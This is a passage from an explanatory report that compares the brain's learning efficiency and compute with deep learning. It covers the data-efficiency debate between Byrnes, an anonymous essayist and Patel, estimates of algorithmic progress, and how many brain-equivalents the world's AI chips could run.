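| With four layers in place of two | 79.5% |
| With separate memories for each step of reasoning | 77.6% |
| With HRM's shortcut for learning | 56.5% |
| Original HRM | 55.0% |

Full backpropagation through a repeated process requires storing every step. HRM uses a shortcut, sending the error back through only the last step of each network. This saves memory and, according to Wang and colleagues, is more like the brain. But Jolicoeur-Martineau found that backpropagating through a complete cycle of reasoning improved accuracy by about 31 points, so the shortcut made the model much less accurate, at least on these puzzles.

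The table also gives mixed evidence on whether spare capacity helps. TRM did better with fewer layers when it repeated its reasoning more often, probably because a larger network memorised the 1,000 training puzzles. BBF benefited from a larger network, so neither result supports a general rule about size.

Later studies also conclude that repetition matters more than hierarchy. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) bases this conclusion on earlier analyses. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five designs and found that HRM and simpler transformers with repeated steps all steadily corrected their answers over 16 rounds, while a plain transformer stayed at more than 30 wrong cells per grid. The brain certainly uses feedback, so these results still support the most general part of HRM's biological inspiration.

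How much TRM gains from repetition after training is also somewhat uncertain. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that it gets most of its performance at the first step of recursion. Much of its score also depends on answering up to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with changed colours or orientation, and taking the most common answer.

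Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the ARC models in about three days on four H100s. At full speed, those GPUs would perform 1e21 FLOP in that time, which is a three-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute but a twentieth of what Byrnes expects for an entire human-level mind. TRM cannot hold a conversation, and its best Sudoku version scored zero on mazes. ARC Prize points out that models of this type do their important task-specific training at test time, so their small size understates the compute needed to solve something new. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison, a custom system built on Grok 4 scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, far above either small model, though with vastly more parameters and general training.

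None of the brain-inspired systems described here has matched language models across general tasks with orders of magnitude less training compute. HRM and TRM take little compute to train but are narrow, SpikingBrain is general but starts from a trained transformer, and the Atari agents learn each game separately. Byrnes expects a method that has not yet been discovered, so these limits do not refute him. But his training estimate still rests on what the brain seems to achieve, because no working machine achieves anything similar.

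## Does the gap survive a fair comparison?

A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent some 17 years learning how objects and people move, whereas the network that steers a self-driving car starts from random parameters. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in June, argues that unequal comparisons like this one account for most of the brain's apparent advantage. It also suggests that closing the rest of the gap will mostly take more computation than frontier systems use today. If so, people's ability to learn from little data is no reason to expect that a gaming PC could train a general AI.

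### The essay's case

The essay begins with priors, and its main evidence is the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, in which people lost much of their skill at a video game once its objects were unrecognisable. A commenter added the reverse case of EMPA, the program that played simple games about as efficiently as people after programmers had given it human-like concepts. Another commenter objected that EMPA is not a deep learning system, so it can't show what deep learning would do with the same priors. That is fair, but EMPA does show how much efficiency can come from prior knowledge. Priors don't explain people's whole advantage, though, as the most heavily disguised version of Dubey's game showed.

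The comparison of text is also unequal. A 12-year-old has encountered perhaps 100 million words, while developers train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens, but the child's words come with sights, sounds and touch. The essay estimates that about 300 terabytes pass through a child's optic nerves by the age of 12, compared with 80 terabytes for 40 trillion tokens of text. Byrnes replied in the comments that blind and deafblind people are just as competent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a counter-essay from the same month, that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in even less language than others. These examples are strong evidence against sensory data as the explanation for the gap.

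The essay then describes ways for machines to learn more from the same data. Dreamer 4, a 2025 program, learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It practised inside its own learned simulation and never played the real game during training. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data.

Another method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, finds pairs of related documents in a text collection and trains a model to write one document in each pair from the other. Developers then add the model's output to the training text. At best, this improved question answering about 60% as much as having 20 times as much original text would have. Both methods save data by doing more computation on each piece of it.

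Some methods save both data and compute. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of patterns from cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to simple rules. The model then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one trained from scratch. The essay's author expects such methods to become rarer as researchers use up the easy improvements. The author concludes that the best consumer GPU is probably at least three orders of magnitude too weak to train a general AI, but offers no calculation for that figure.

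### Byrnes's replies

Byrnes agreed that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving practice with a self-driving car's entire training. To give both sides the same experience, he imagined a known learning algorithm that spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then had 30 hours of driving practice. He thinks no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person, and that companies would already be using one that could.

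The essay's author replied that such a model might be too big for a car's computer, and gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, one of the best Atari agents, could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. The author also conceded that a few ideas are still missing, particularly for learning quickly in a changing world. Nobody has tried either experiment.

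Patel thinks the driving gap is still three to four orders of magnitude if we count a teenager's whole life. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software, which at 30 miles per hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,700 times as long. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million miles on public roads are only about 75 times the teenager's waking hours, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Patel's figure fits Tesla better than Waymo, and neither company necessarily needed every mile.

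Byrnes also doubts that replay and planning explain why people need so little data. Someone replaying a memory pays little attention to the world, so replay takes time from new experience. EfficientZero had no such limit and simulated about 15,000 moves for every real one. Another commenter suggested that the brain might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes found implausible. The fast replay in sleeping rats is some evidence for this, but it falls far short of thousands of simulated actions for each real one.

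### Could size explain the gap?

The essay also attributes part of the gap to the brain's size. Its author counts 150 trillion synapses in the brain and accepts a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models. If a synapse is equivalent to a parameter, the brain is 15 times as large as the model. The difference in size is far greater for a self-driving car. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters.

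Patel uses the Chinchilla scaling laws to argue that size can't explain most of the gap. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and A and B are constants. DeepMind's researchers estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28.

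When a developer splits a fixed amount of compute between model size and data to minimize loss, the size term A/N^α is β/α, or about 0.82, times the data term. In an infinitely large model the size term disappears, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The developer can then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. He thinks people are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than current models, so they must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

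His calculation assumes that developers choose the most efficient model size for their training compute. Many instead train smaller models on much more text, because small models cost less to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the Chinchilla recommendation. A model trained that way would gain more from being larger, and the formula allows a larger model to match it with roughly 100 to 200 times less data.

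This weakens Patel's argument but does not overturn it. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. A 40-trillion-token training set is 200,000 times as large. Even an infinitely large model would need at least 1,000 times as much text as a person. However, the formula describes transformers, and another learning method might gain more from size. Byrnes thinks the account of the brain as an enormous language model is coherent but wrong.

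### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. In the main track, each model could train on up to 100 million words and go through them up to ten times. A smaller track allowed 10 million words.

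In the main track, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 the organisers got from a version of the previous year's winner. In the smaller track, the best entry scored 58.3, slightly above the old design's 57.3. Changing the training task or the network's architecture helped more than the most popular approach, presenting easy material first.

The models came closer to human performance on some skills than on others. Some could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. Most did little better than guessing on a test of basic world knowledge, and all scored below humans on a broader set of language tasks.

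The organisers also wanted to test in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, but concluded that models trained on so little text could not do this reliably. In earlier research, the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, so existing models apparently need many times a child's supply of words to develop the ability. This is a problem for the June essay, because in-context learning is its main evidence that a network with good priors learns quickly.

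BabyLM is still unfair to the models in one respect, because they use far less computation than a child does. The larger version of the old winner has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, which takes about 1.2e18 FLOP. At Byrnes's upper limit, a brain performs about 4e22 FLOP by the age of 13, about 35,000 times as much as the model used. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules limit words and repetitions but not FLOP, so a team could use a much larger model. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between compute and scores in the two text-only tracks, but none of the entries came near the brain's total. In February, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 edition, which adds a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

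Kim and colleagues tested how far extra compute can make up for scarce text. They used 200 million tokens from the web, which matches Patel's estimate for a person. When they repeated the text too often or made the model too large, it fitted the training text too closely and its predictions got worse. Penalising large parameters about 30 times as heavily as usual solved this. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one larger model. They estimated that, with infinitely many models of infinite size, this approach would match the standard one trained on 5.17 times as much text.

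Even part of that saving takes a lot of compute. Training eight models of 300 million parameters with the best single-model settings takes about 4.6e19 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times the compute for the small model that the Chinchilla rule recommends for 200 million tokens. Running the result doesn't have to take more compute, since one 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate the eight kept 83% of the benefit.

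The gain was larger when Kim and colleagues gave an existing model further training on mathematical text. Their approach did better with 4 billion tokens than the standard method with 73 billion, which they calculate as a 17.5-fold data saving. These results support the essay's view that developers can use more compute to make up for less data. They also support Patel, because savings of 5 or 17.5 times are far smaller than a 200,000-fold difference.

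### Learning something new

When we measure how quickly an adult learns a new card game, we don't count their childhood, so a fair comparison should also leave out a model's earlier training. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* points out that trained models can often pick up a new notation or writing style from a few examples, about as efficiently as people do. But this learning doesn't change their parameters, so they lose it when the conversation ends.

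Patel thinks that even trained models are inefficient at learning lasting new skills. AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to produce examples for each skill, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice. His evidence is industry practice, which doesn't establish the least data a model could learn from. But companies probably wouldn't spend billions of dollars a year on this material if a few examples worked as well.

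ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a more direct test. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions a system takes to complete each level, compared with a human baseline. At launch, ARC Prize squared the ratio of baseline actions to the system's actions, so a system that needed ten times as many actions as the baseline earned 1% for that level.

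A high score means that a system learns unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people need. It isn't evidence that the system learns with little computation, because the score doesn't count the computation used in the original training run or in choosing each action. The games are also too small to test the lasting professional skills Patel has in mind.

### Cost per fact and cost per thought

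Language models also learn far more than any one person does, including dozens of languages and something about almost every academic subject. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* suggests that a model may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined. This is hard to check because people's knowledge overlaps and there is no agreed way to count it.

Byrnes guesses that GPT-3, an older and smaller model, has 100 times the book knowledge of one person. If so, its 3e23 FLOP of training comes to 3e21 FLOP per person's worth of knowledge. Byrnes thinks about a tenth of the cortex stores this kind of knowledge. If the cortex runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, that tenth performs about 6e21 FLOP in 20 years. GPT-3 may therefore have used about half as much computation per fact as a person does.

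However, Byrnes's claim is about the total compute needed to train one competent system. Even if GPT-3 holds the knowledge of 100 people, a company that needs only an AI engineer can't train one with a hundredth of the compute by leaving out what the other 99 know. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes also argues that people's main advantage is their ability to figure out tasks they don't know how to do, rather than how much they know.

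His comparison of a 0.3-second thought with a token also lets us divide the total into steps. On the corrected figures, the brain uses roughly three times as much computation per thought as GPT-3 uses per token in training. The difference is larger for some newer models when they are generating text rather than training. DeepSeek's R1 needs about 7e10 FLOP to produce a token, so the 3e12 FLOP of one thought would produce about 40 tokens. These estimates are very rough, not least because the brain's rate is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

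The brain can use more computation per step and still use less in total, because it takes far fewer steps. At 0.3 seconds per step, it takes about 2 billion steps in twenty years, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. On these figures, GPT-3 used about 50 times as much computation in total as the comparable part of the brain.

### Has machine learning already found the cortex's methods?

The researcher Beren Millidge has written that machine learning models clearly use many of the same principles as the cortex. One piece of evidence is that artificial networks trained on photographs develop edge detectors similar to those in the visual cortex. If he is right, any remaining gap may come mostly from size, data and engineering, and researchers may not need a fundamentally new kind of algorithm to close it.

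But similar representations don't show that two systems needed similar amounts of data or computation to learn them. For example, DQN and BBF reached similar average scores on Atari games, although DQN needed about 500 times as much play. A commenter on another essay objected that many parts of the brain, described coarsely enough, perform something like regression (fitting a formula to data), so the resemblance may be weak evidence about the brain in particular.

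Byrnes thinks the differences are substantial because people keep learning throughout life, don't learn by direct imitation as language models do, and have cortical circuits that look nothing like transformer layers. Millidge himself points out in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) that animals with tiny brains often behave flexibly in a complex world. Brain size alone can't explain that, so these animals must either learn efficiently or inherit a great deal.

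### What each correction removes

| Correction | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Equal priors | Much of the gap in simple games | A smaller human advantage even with most cues disguised |
| Counting sensory data | The gap in total bytes received | Blind and deafblind people who learn without most of those bytes |
| A larger model | A factor of about 8.5, or up to 200 for small models trained on extra text | At least a factor of 1,000 in language data |
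| More compute on scarce text | A factor of 5 to 17.5 in data | Most of the gap in language data |
| Testing trained models on new tasks | Much of the gap in small tasks, such as picking up a new notation | Lasting skills, and the compute of the original training |
| Dividing by breadth of knowledge | Possibly the whole gap in FLOP per fact | The total FLOP needed for one competent system |
| Comparing single thoughts | The idea that the brain uses less computation at each step | The brain's much smaller number of steps |

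Most of these corrections concern data, whereas Byrnes told the essay's author that he mainly relies on an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. Imagination and replay may use a great deal of compute, but the total for an upbringing already includes that compute. So if the brain runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, GPT-4's training still used about as much compute as 320 upbringings. The essay is right that people's data efficiency doesn't prove that there is a training algorithm that needs little compute. Showing that there isn't one would require evidence that the brain computes much faster than Byrnes thinks, or that chips can't run the brain's methods with a similar number of operations.

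## How fast is deep learning becoming more efficient?

If a brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took about 790 times as much computation as a human upbringing. Developers might close that gap without learning from the brain, because they keep finding ways to train models with less compute. Estimates of this algorithmic progress range from a factor of about 1.3 to a factor of about 60 per year, largely because researchers disagree about what to count.

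### How researchers measure it

Suppose one developer needs 9e23 FLOP to reach a given score, and a year later another needs only 3e23. Training has then become three times as efficient. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI* (2026), a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress", because some of the saving may come from better training data.

The score can be a model's accuracy at predicting text or its results on benchmarks. Better training data can raise benchmark results a lot, but it does little to improve predictions on a fixed collection of text.

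Most estimates use models that developers have already released. A researcher can choose a score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draw a line through them. Researchers can also fit a formula to many models at once. Data are scarce for both approaches because many developers keep their training compute secret. Compute has also grown steadily over time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more compute from that of newer methods. Researchers can separate the two by training models with old and new methods side by side, but most can only afford to train small models.

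### Estimates from released models

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which fitted a formula to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly three times a year. This estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length. With updated data, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

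The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho concedes that the criticism may be "devastating".

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

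C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Among the most capable models, k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by about 6, or e^(0.297/0.168).

The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two families imply progress of four to five times a year, and the third implies 20 times. Allowing for statistical error, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which they did not have enough data to test.

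Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, got a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Using models from 2023 to 2025, he fitted a separate trend line for the training compute needed to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The median line gave an improvement of 16 times a year, and a weighted average gave about 60. His overall guess is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

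Scher measured how quickly developers can reduce the compute needed to repeat an achievement. These developers can train on the earlier model's output and know that the goal is achievable, so his figure is much weaker evidence of how fast better methods improve the most capable models.

One critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 inflated the result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using far more compute, so later models look efficient by comparison. When Scher removed both models, the average improvement fell to 44-fold per year but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

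Grok 3 still badly distorts one of the lines, which implies a gain of 30,000 times a year. Grok 3 was the first model to reach that score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week. Scher's median is therefore more trustworthy than his average. Even 16 times a year may be too high, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and recent models often reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with inference compute.

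Other summaries give lower estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into one of about 2.5 times a year. The estimate he considers most relevant to his purpose, about 3.2 times a year, is for the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on science questions, which can fall quickly even if the compute needed for training does not.

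### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

Ho's 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations responsible. They ran ablation experiments, removing one improvement at a time to measure how much more compute a model then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

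Together, all the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the switch to transformers, made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. They then included estimates from other research for innovations they had not tested, such as better data and mixture-of-experts models. That brought the total to about 76, which is still less than 1% of 22,000.

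They found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. Before transformers, language models were often LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction and 29 times as much to reach a better level, so the transformer's advantage grows as training runs get larger.

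Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers saves a factor of about 352. A further factor of 3.7 comes from the Chinchilla laws, which corrected earlier advice to spend too much of a growing budget on larger models and too little on data. This correction also matters more in large runs. Everything else saves a factor of about 2.6:

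352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The paper's unrounded total is a 3,360-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The two innovations that depend on scale account for 88% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale. For someone training with 1e16 FLOP, total progress over the period may have been about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reports that three widely used improvements together cut the compute needed to train a small copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of about 3.5. He estimates that the transformer reduced compute by a factor of 10 to 50 or more in large training runs.

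Scale-dependence also means that the rate of progress depends on the starting point. Suppose developers add mixture-of-experts to a transformer once and then only make their training runs larger each year. Their models become about 63% more efficient annually relative to an LSTM, but progress relative to an ordinary transformer is zero because they stay exactly twice as efficient. Anyone starting from a modern transformer has already benefited from the switch from LSTMs and needs new ideas to save more compute.

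### Byrnes's account

Byrnes builds on these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm have reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year, not counting the transformer or the Chinchilla correction. He allows a factor of two or three for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another factor of two for changes they did not examine. Byrnes has never trained an LLM and says he wrote the essay quickly.

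Byrnes attributes much of the remaining progress to data. Developers now filter their text carefully, pay experts to write more, and use distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality. A commenter objected that distillation should give only a one-off gain. Byrnes replied that small models keep improving because the larger models they learn from keep improving.

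Engineers also tune training to particular hardware. This can speed up training a lot at first, but the gains are limited because no chip can exceed its peak speed. One commenter pointed out that a 2019 system used 30% of its single chip's peak speed, and Llama 3.1 used about 40% across 16,000 chips. Much of the engineering between those two systems went into maintaining similar utilization on ever larger clusters.

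Byrnes suspects that Amodei counted some of this work as algorithmic progress when he estimated in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. For example, a company's chips might be busy 60% of the time, but only 40% after it buys more chips, because of communication delays. If its engineers restore the 60%, they have multiplied efficiency by 1.5, but the company is no more efficient than before the purchase. However, Amodei has far better access to the facts than Byrnes, and a commenter noted that he was describing the current rate rather than the average over many years.

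Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2. According to Karpathy, nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours on eight H100s, at a cost of $73. That is about 600 times cheaper after seven years. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning) × 8 (data) = 600

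Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or a factor of about 1.9 per year. The learning algorithms alone improved by a factor of about 1.26 per year. But Byrnes chose these factors to fit a known total, so the example shows only that his account is possible.

Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. At 1e19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The design gain equals 1.24 times a year, close to Byrnes's estimate. Together, the newest design and data gave a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57 times a year. As in the ablations, this is well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two savings.

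The experiment probably understates progress at large scale. Some of the newer designs mainly stop large training runs from breaking down, and a small run cannot show that benefit. Careful filtering may help small models most, because they have less capacity for worthless text. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or text written by experts.

### Ho's reply

Ho accepts much of this criticism, including of his own work, and says that almost all existing estimates were misleading. He also had his own doubts about fast rates, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look that different in design. They came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's training would be a million times more efficient. Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading, and Ho agrees that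 data probably explains much of the gain.

Ho still thinks overall progress is fast. His best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. One of his examples compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does much better on an exam covering many academic subjects. Ho estimates that this improvement is equivalent to efficiency rising two to five times a year.

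Ho also doubts that scale-dependence explains everything. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 1e17 FLOP, so their main result is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude. And in the year before Ho wrote, models improved without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than larger training runs do.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that Ho's 2024 data includes models of different sizes from the same years, so the formula should have found no progress if newer models were no better than older ones trained with the same compute. That is true in principle, but compute and release dates are so closely correlated in the data that the formula may not separate their effects well.

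Ho and Byrnes disagree mostly about what to include. Ho counts data and post-training because a developer who wants a certain capability benefits from both. Byrnes's narrower figure is more relevant to brain-like learning. He expects this future method not to get its abilities from training data, so better-filtered web pages would not help it much.

### How long would the gap take to close?

At a constant rate of progress, the time needed to close an efficiency gap is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain. For a 790-fold gap and a threefold yearly gain, that is 6.67 / 1.10, or about six years. The last column of the table uses Byrnes's estimate that brain-like training would take 2e22 FLOP, 1/25,000 of Grok 4's total.

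| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Years to close a gap of 790 | Years to close a gap of 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Byrnes, core algorithms only | 25 | 39 |
| 1.57 times | Patel and Han, small models | 15 | 22 |
| 2.5 times | Tadepalli, combined estimate | 7.3 | 11 |
| 3 times | Ho's 2024 estimate | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 estimate | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 2.9 | 4.4 |
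| 16 times | MIRI, median | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.6 | 2.5 |

These are estimates of the time needed to match Grok 4's abilities, which fall short of an adult's in many ways. If efficiency tripled every year for six years, a developer could train a model as good as Grok 4 with the compute of one human upbringing, but this progress would not give the model any ability that Grok 4 lacked. Similarly, nanochat costs $73 to train because it only has to match a model from 2019.

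The largest training runs are also unlikely to shrink, because developers generally use efficiency gains to train more capable models rather than to save money. The compute used in these runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that growth continued for six years, the largest run would take about 12 million times the compute of an upbringing, up from 790 times, even as the compute needed to match Grok 4 fell sharply. Such growth may well prove unaffordable.

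Two sources of past progress may also contribute less in future. Gains that depend on scale would shrink as developers moved from 5e26 FLOP down towards 6e23. Distillation requires somebody to have trained a larger model first. Ho's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

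The faster estimates are more useful for predicting what happens after someone builds a human-level AI by conventional means. Suppose training the first one takes 1e28 FLOP, and a brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s. If efficiency improved threefold each year, it would take nearly nine years to reduce the training compute to what a brain uses during one upbringing. If it improved 16-fold each year, it would take three and a half. Many more developers could then afford to train a human-level AI, even if nobody had discovered how the brain learns.

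## How many brains could today's chips run?

Cheaper training would let more developers build a human-level AI. The number of copies they could run immediately would depend on the chips already in place.

The world had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in early 2024 and 21.3 million at the end of 2025, according to *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 34 million by mid-2026. Sales figures give the same result. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists about 4.5 million H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, sales would add another 13 million in the first half of 2026.

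The total is still rough. Most of the error ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the data include chips that are not yet installed or have worn out. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite a lower Epoch figure of about 20 million AI chips in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. That figure is probably for physical chips, many of which are faster than an H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

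None of these totals includes gaming cards. According to Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by January 2023. Together they perform about 1.1e19 FLOP/s, about the same as 11,000 H100s. The card had been on sale for only a few months, so total sales are much higher now. If gamers owned 100 times as many cards of that class (an arbitrary figure), they would add about 3% to the data-centre stock, or about 13% if both kinds of chip used 8-bit arithmetic.

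### Converting chips into brains

The number of brains that a stock of chips could match, in operations alone, is:

brain-equivalents = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation ÷ brain FLOP/s

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into running brains. It is low if owners use the chips for other work or if the software runs them well below peak speed. At 30% utilisation, ten million H100-equivalents with a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s each provide 3e21 FLOP/s. That is enough to run 3 million brains if each needs 1e15 FLOP/s, or 30 million if each needs 1e14.

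The last column of the table uses 8-bit arithmetic, the precision Epoch AI uses to define an H100-equivalent. An H100 performs about 2e15 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the results double.

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | 10 million H100-equivalents | 34 million | 34 million, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 300 million | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| 1e14 | 30 million | 100 million | 200 million |
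| 1e15 | 3 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| 1e17 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

Uncertainty about the brain's computing rate affects the result far more than uncertainty about anything else in the formula. Byrnes's upper limit for that rate and Dalrymple's estimate differ by a factor of 1,000, so even a twofold error in the number of chips is small by comparison.

The 30% assumption is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that China's deployed inference chips run at 40% to 70% of capacity, but that only 10% to 30% of all the country's installed AI compute is in use at any moment. Those ranges come largely from conversations with other analysts. Using ChinaTalk's central figure of 20% for the whole fleet would lower every number in the table by a third.

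### When memory is the limit

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3.35e12 bytes from it each second. If every H100-equivalent has that much memory, the world's stock holds about 2.7e18 bytes. The table shows how many separate minds would fit in that memory, using Byrnes's two estimates of what an adult brain stores and Cannell's figure of 100 terabytes. It also shows how many could run if each had to read everything it stores 100 times a second, with the chips reading at 30% of their top speed.

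| Storage per mind | Minds that fit in memory | Minds that could read it all 100 times a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes | 270 million | 34 million |
| 100 gigabytes | 27 million | 3.4 million |
| 100 terabytes | 27,000 | 3,400 |

Even at 10 gigabytes per mind, the chips could read from memory fast enough for only a third of the 100 million minds that their arithmetic would allow. Byrnes would reply that most of what a person knows goes unused at any moment. If each thought needs only a tenth of the stored knowledge, the chips could read fast enough for 340 million minds, though only 270 million would fit in memory. At 100 gigabytes per mind, the same assumption would let the chips read fast enough for 34 million minds, of which 27 million would fit.

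Identical copies of a brain-sized network could share memory. By Cannell's figures, 1,000 GPUs can hold one such network and run about 1,000 copies of it, so 34 million chips could run about 34 million copies at full speed. But Byrnes thinks a real general AI must keep learning while it works. Copies that learned different things would each need memory for at least their own changes.

Memory already limits some conventional AI. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) uses the term "memory capacity wall" for cases where a chip running AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks) runs out of memory while much of its arithmetic capacity and bandwidth sits unused. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also bases its count of research agents on memory bandwidth rather than operations.

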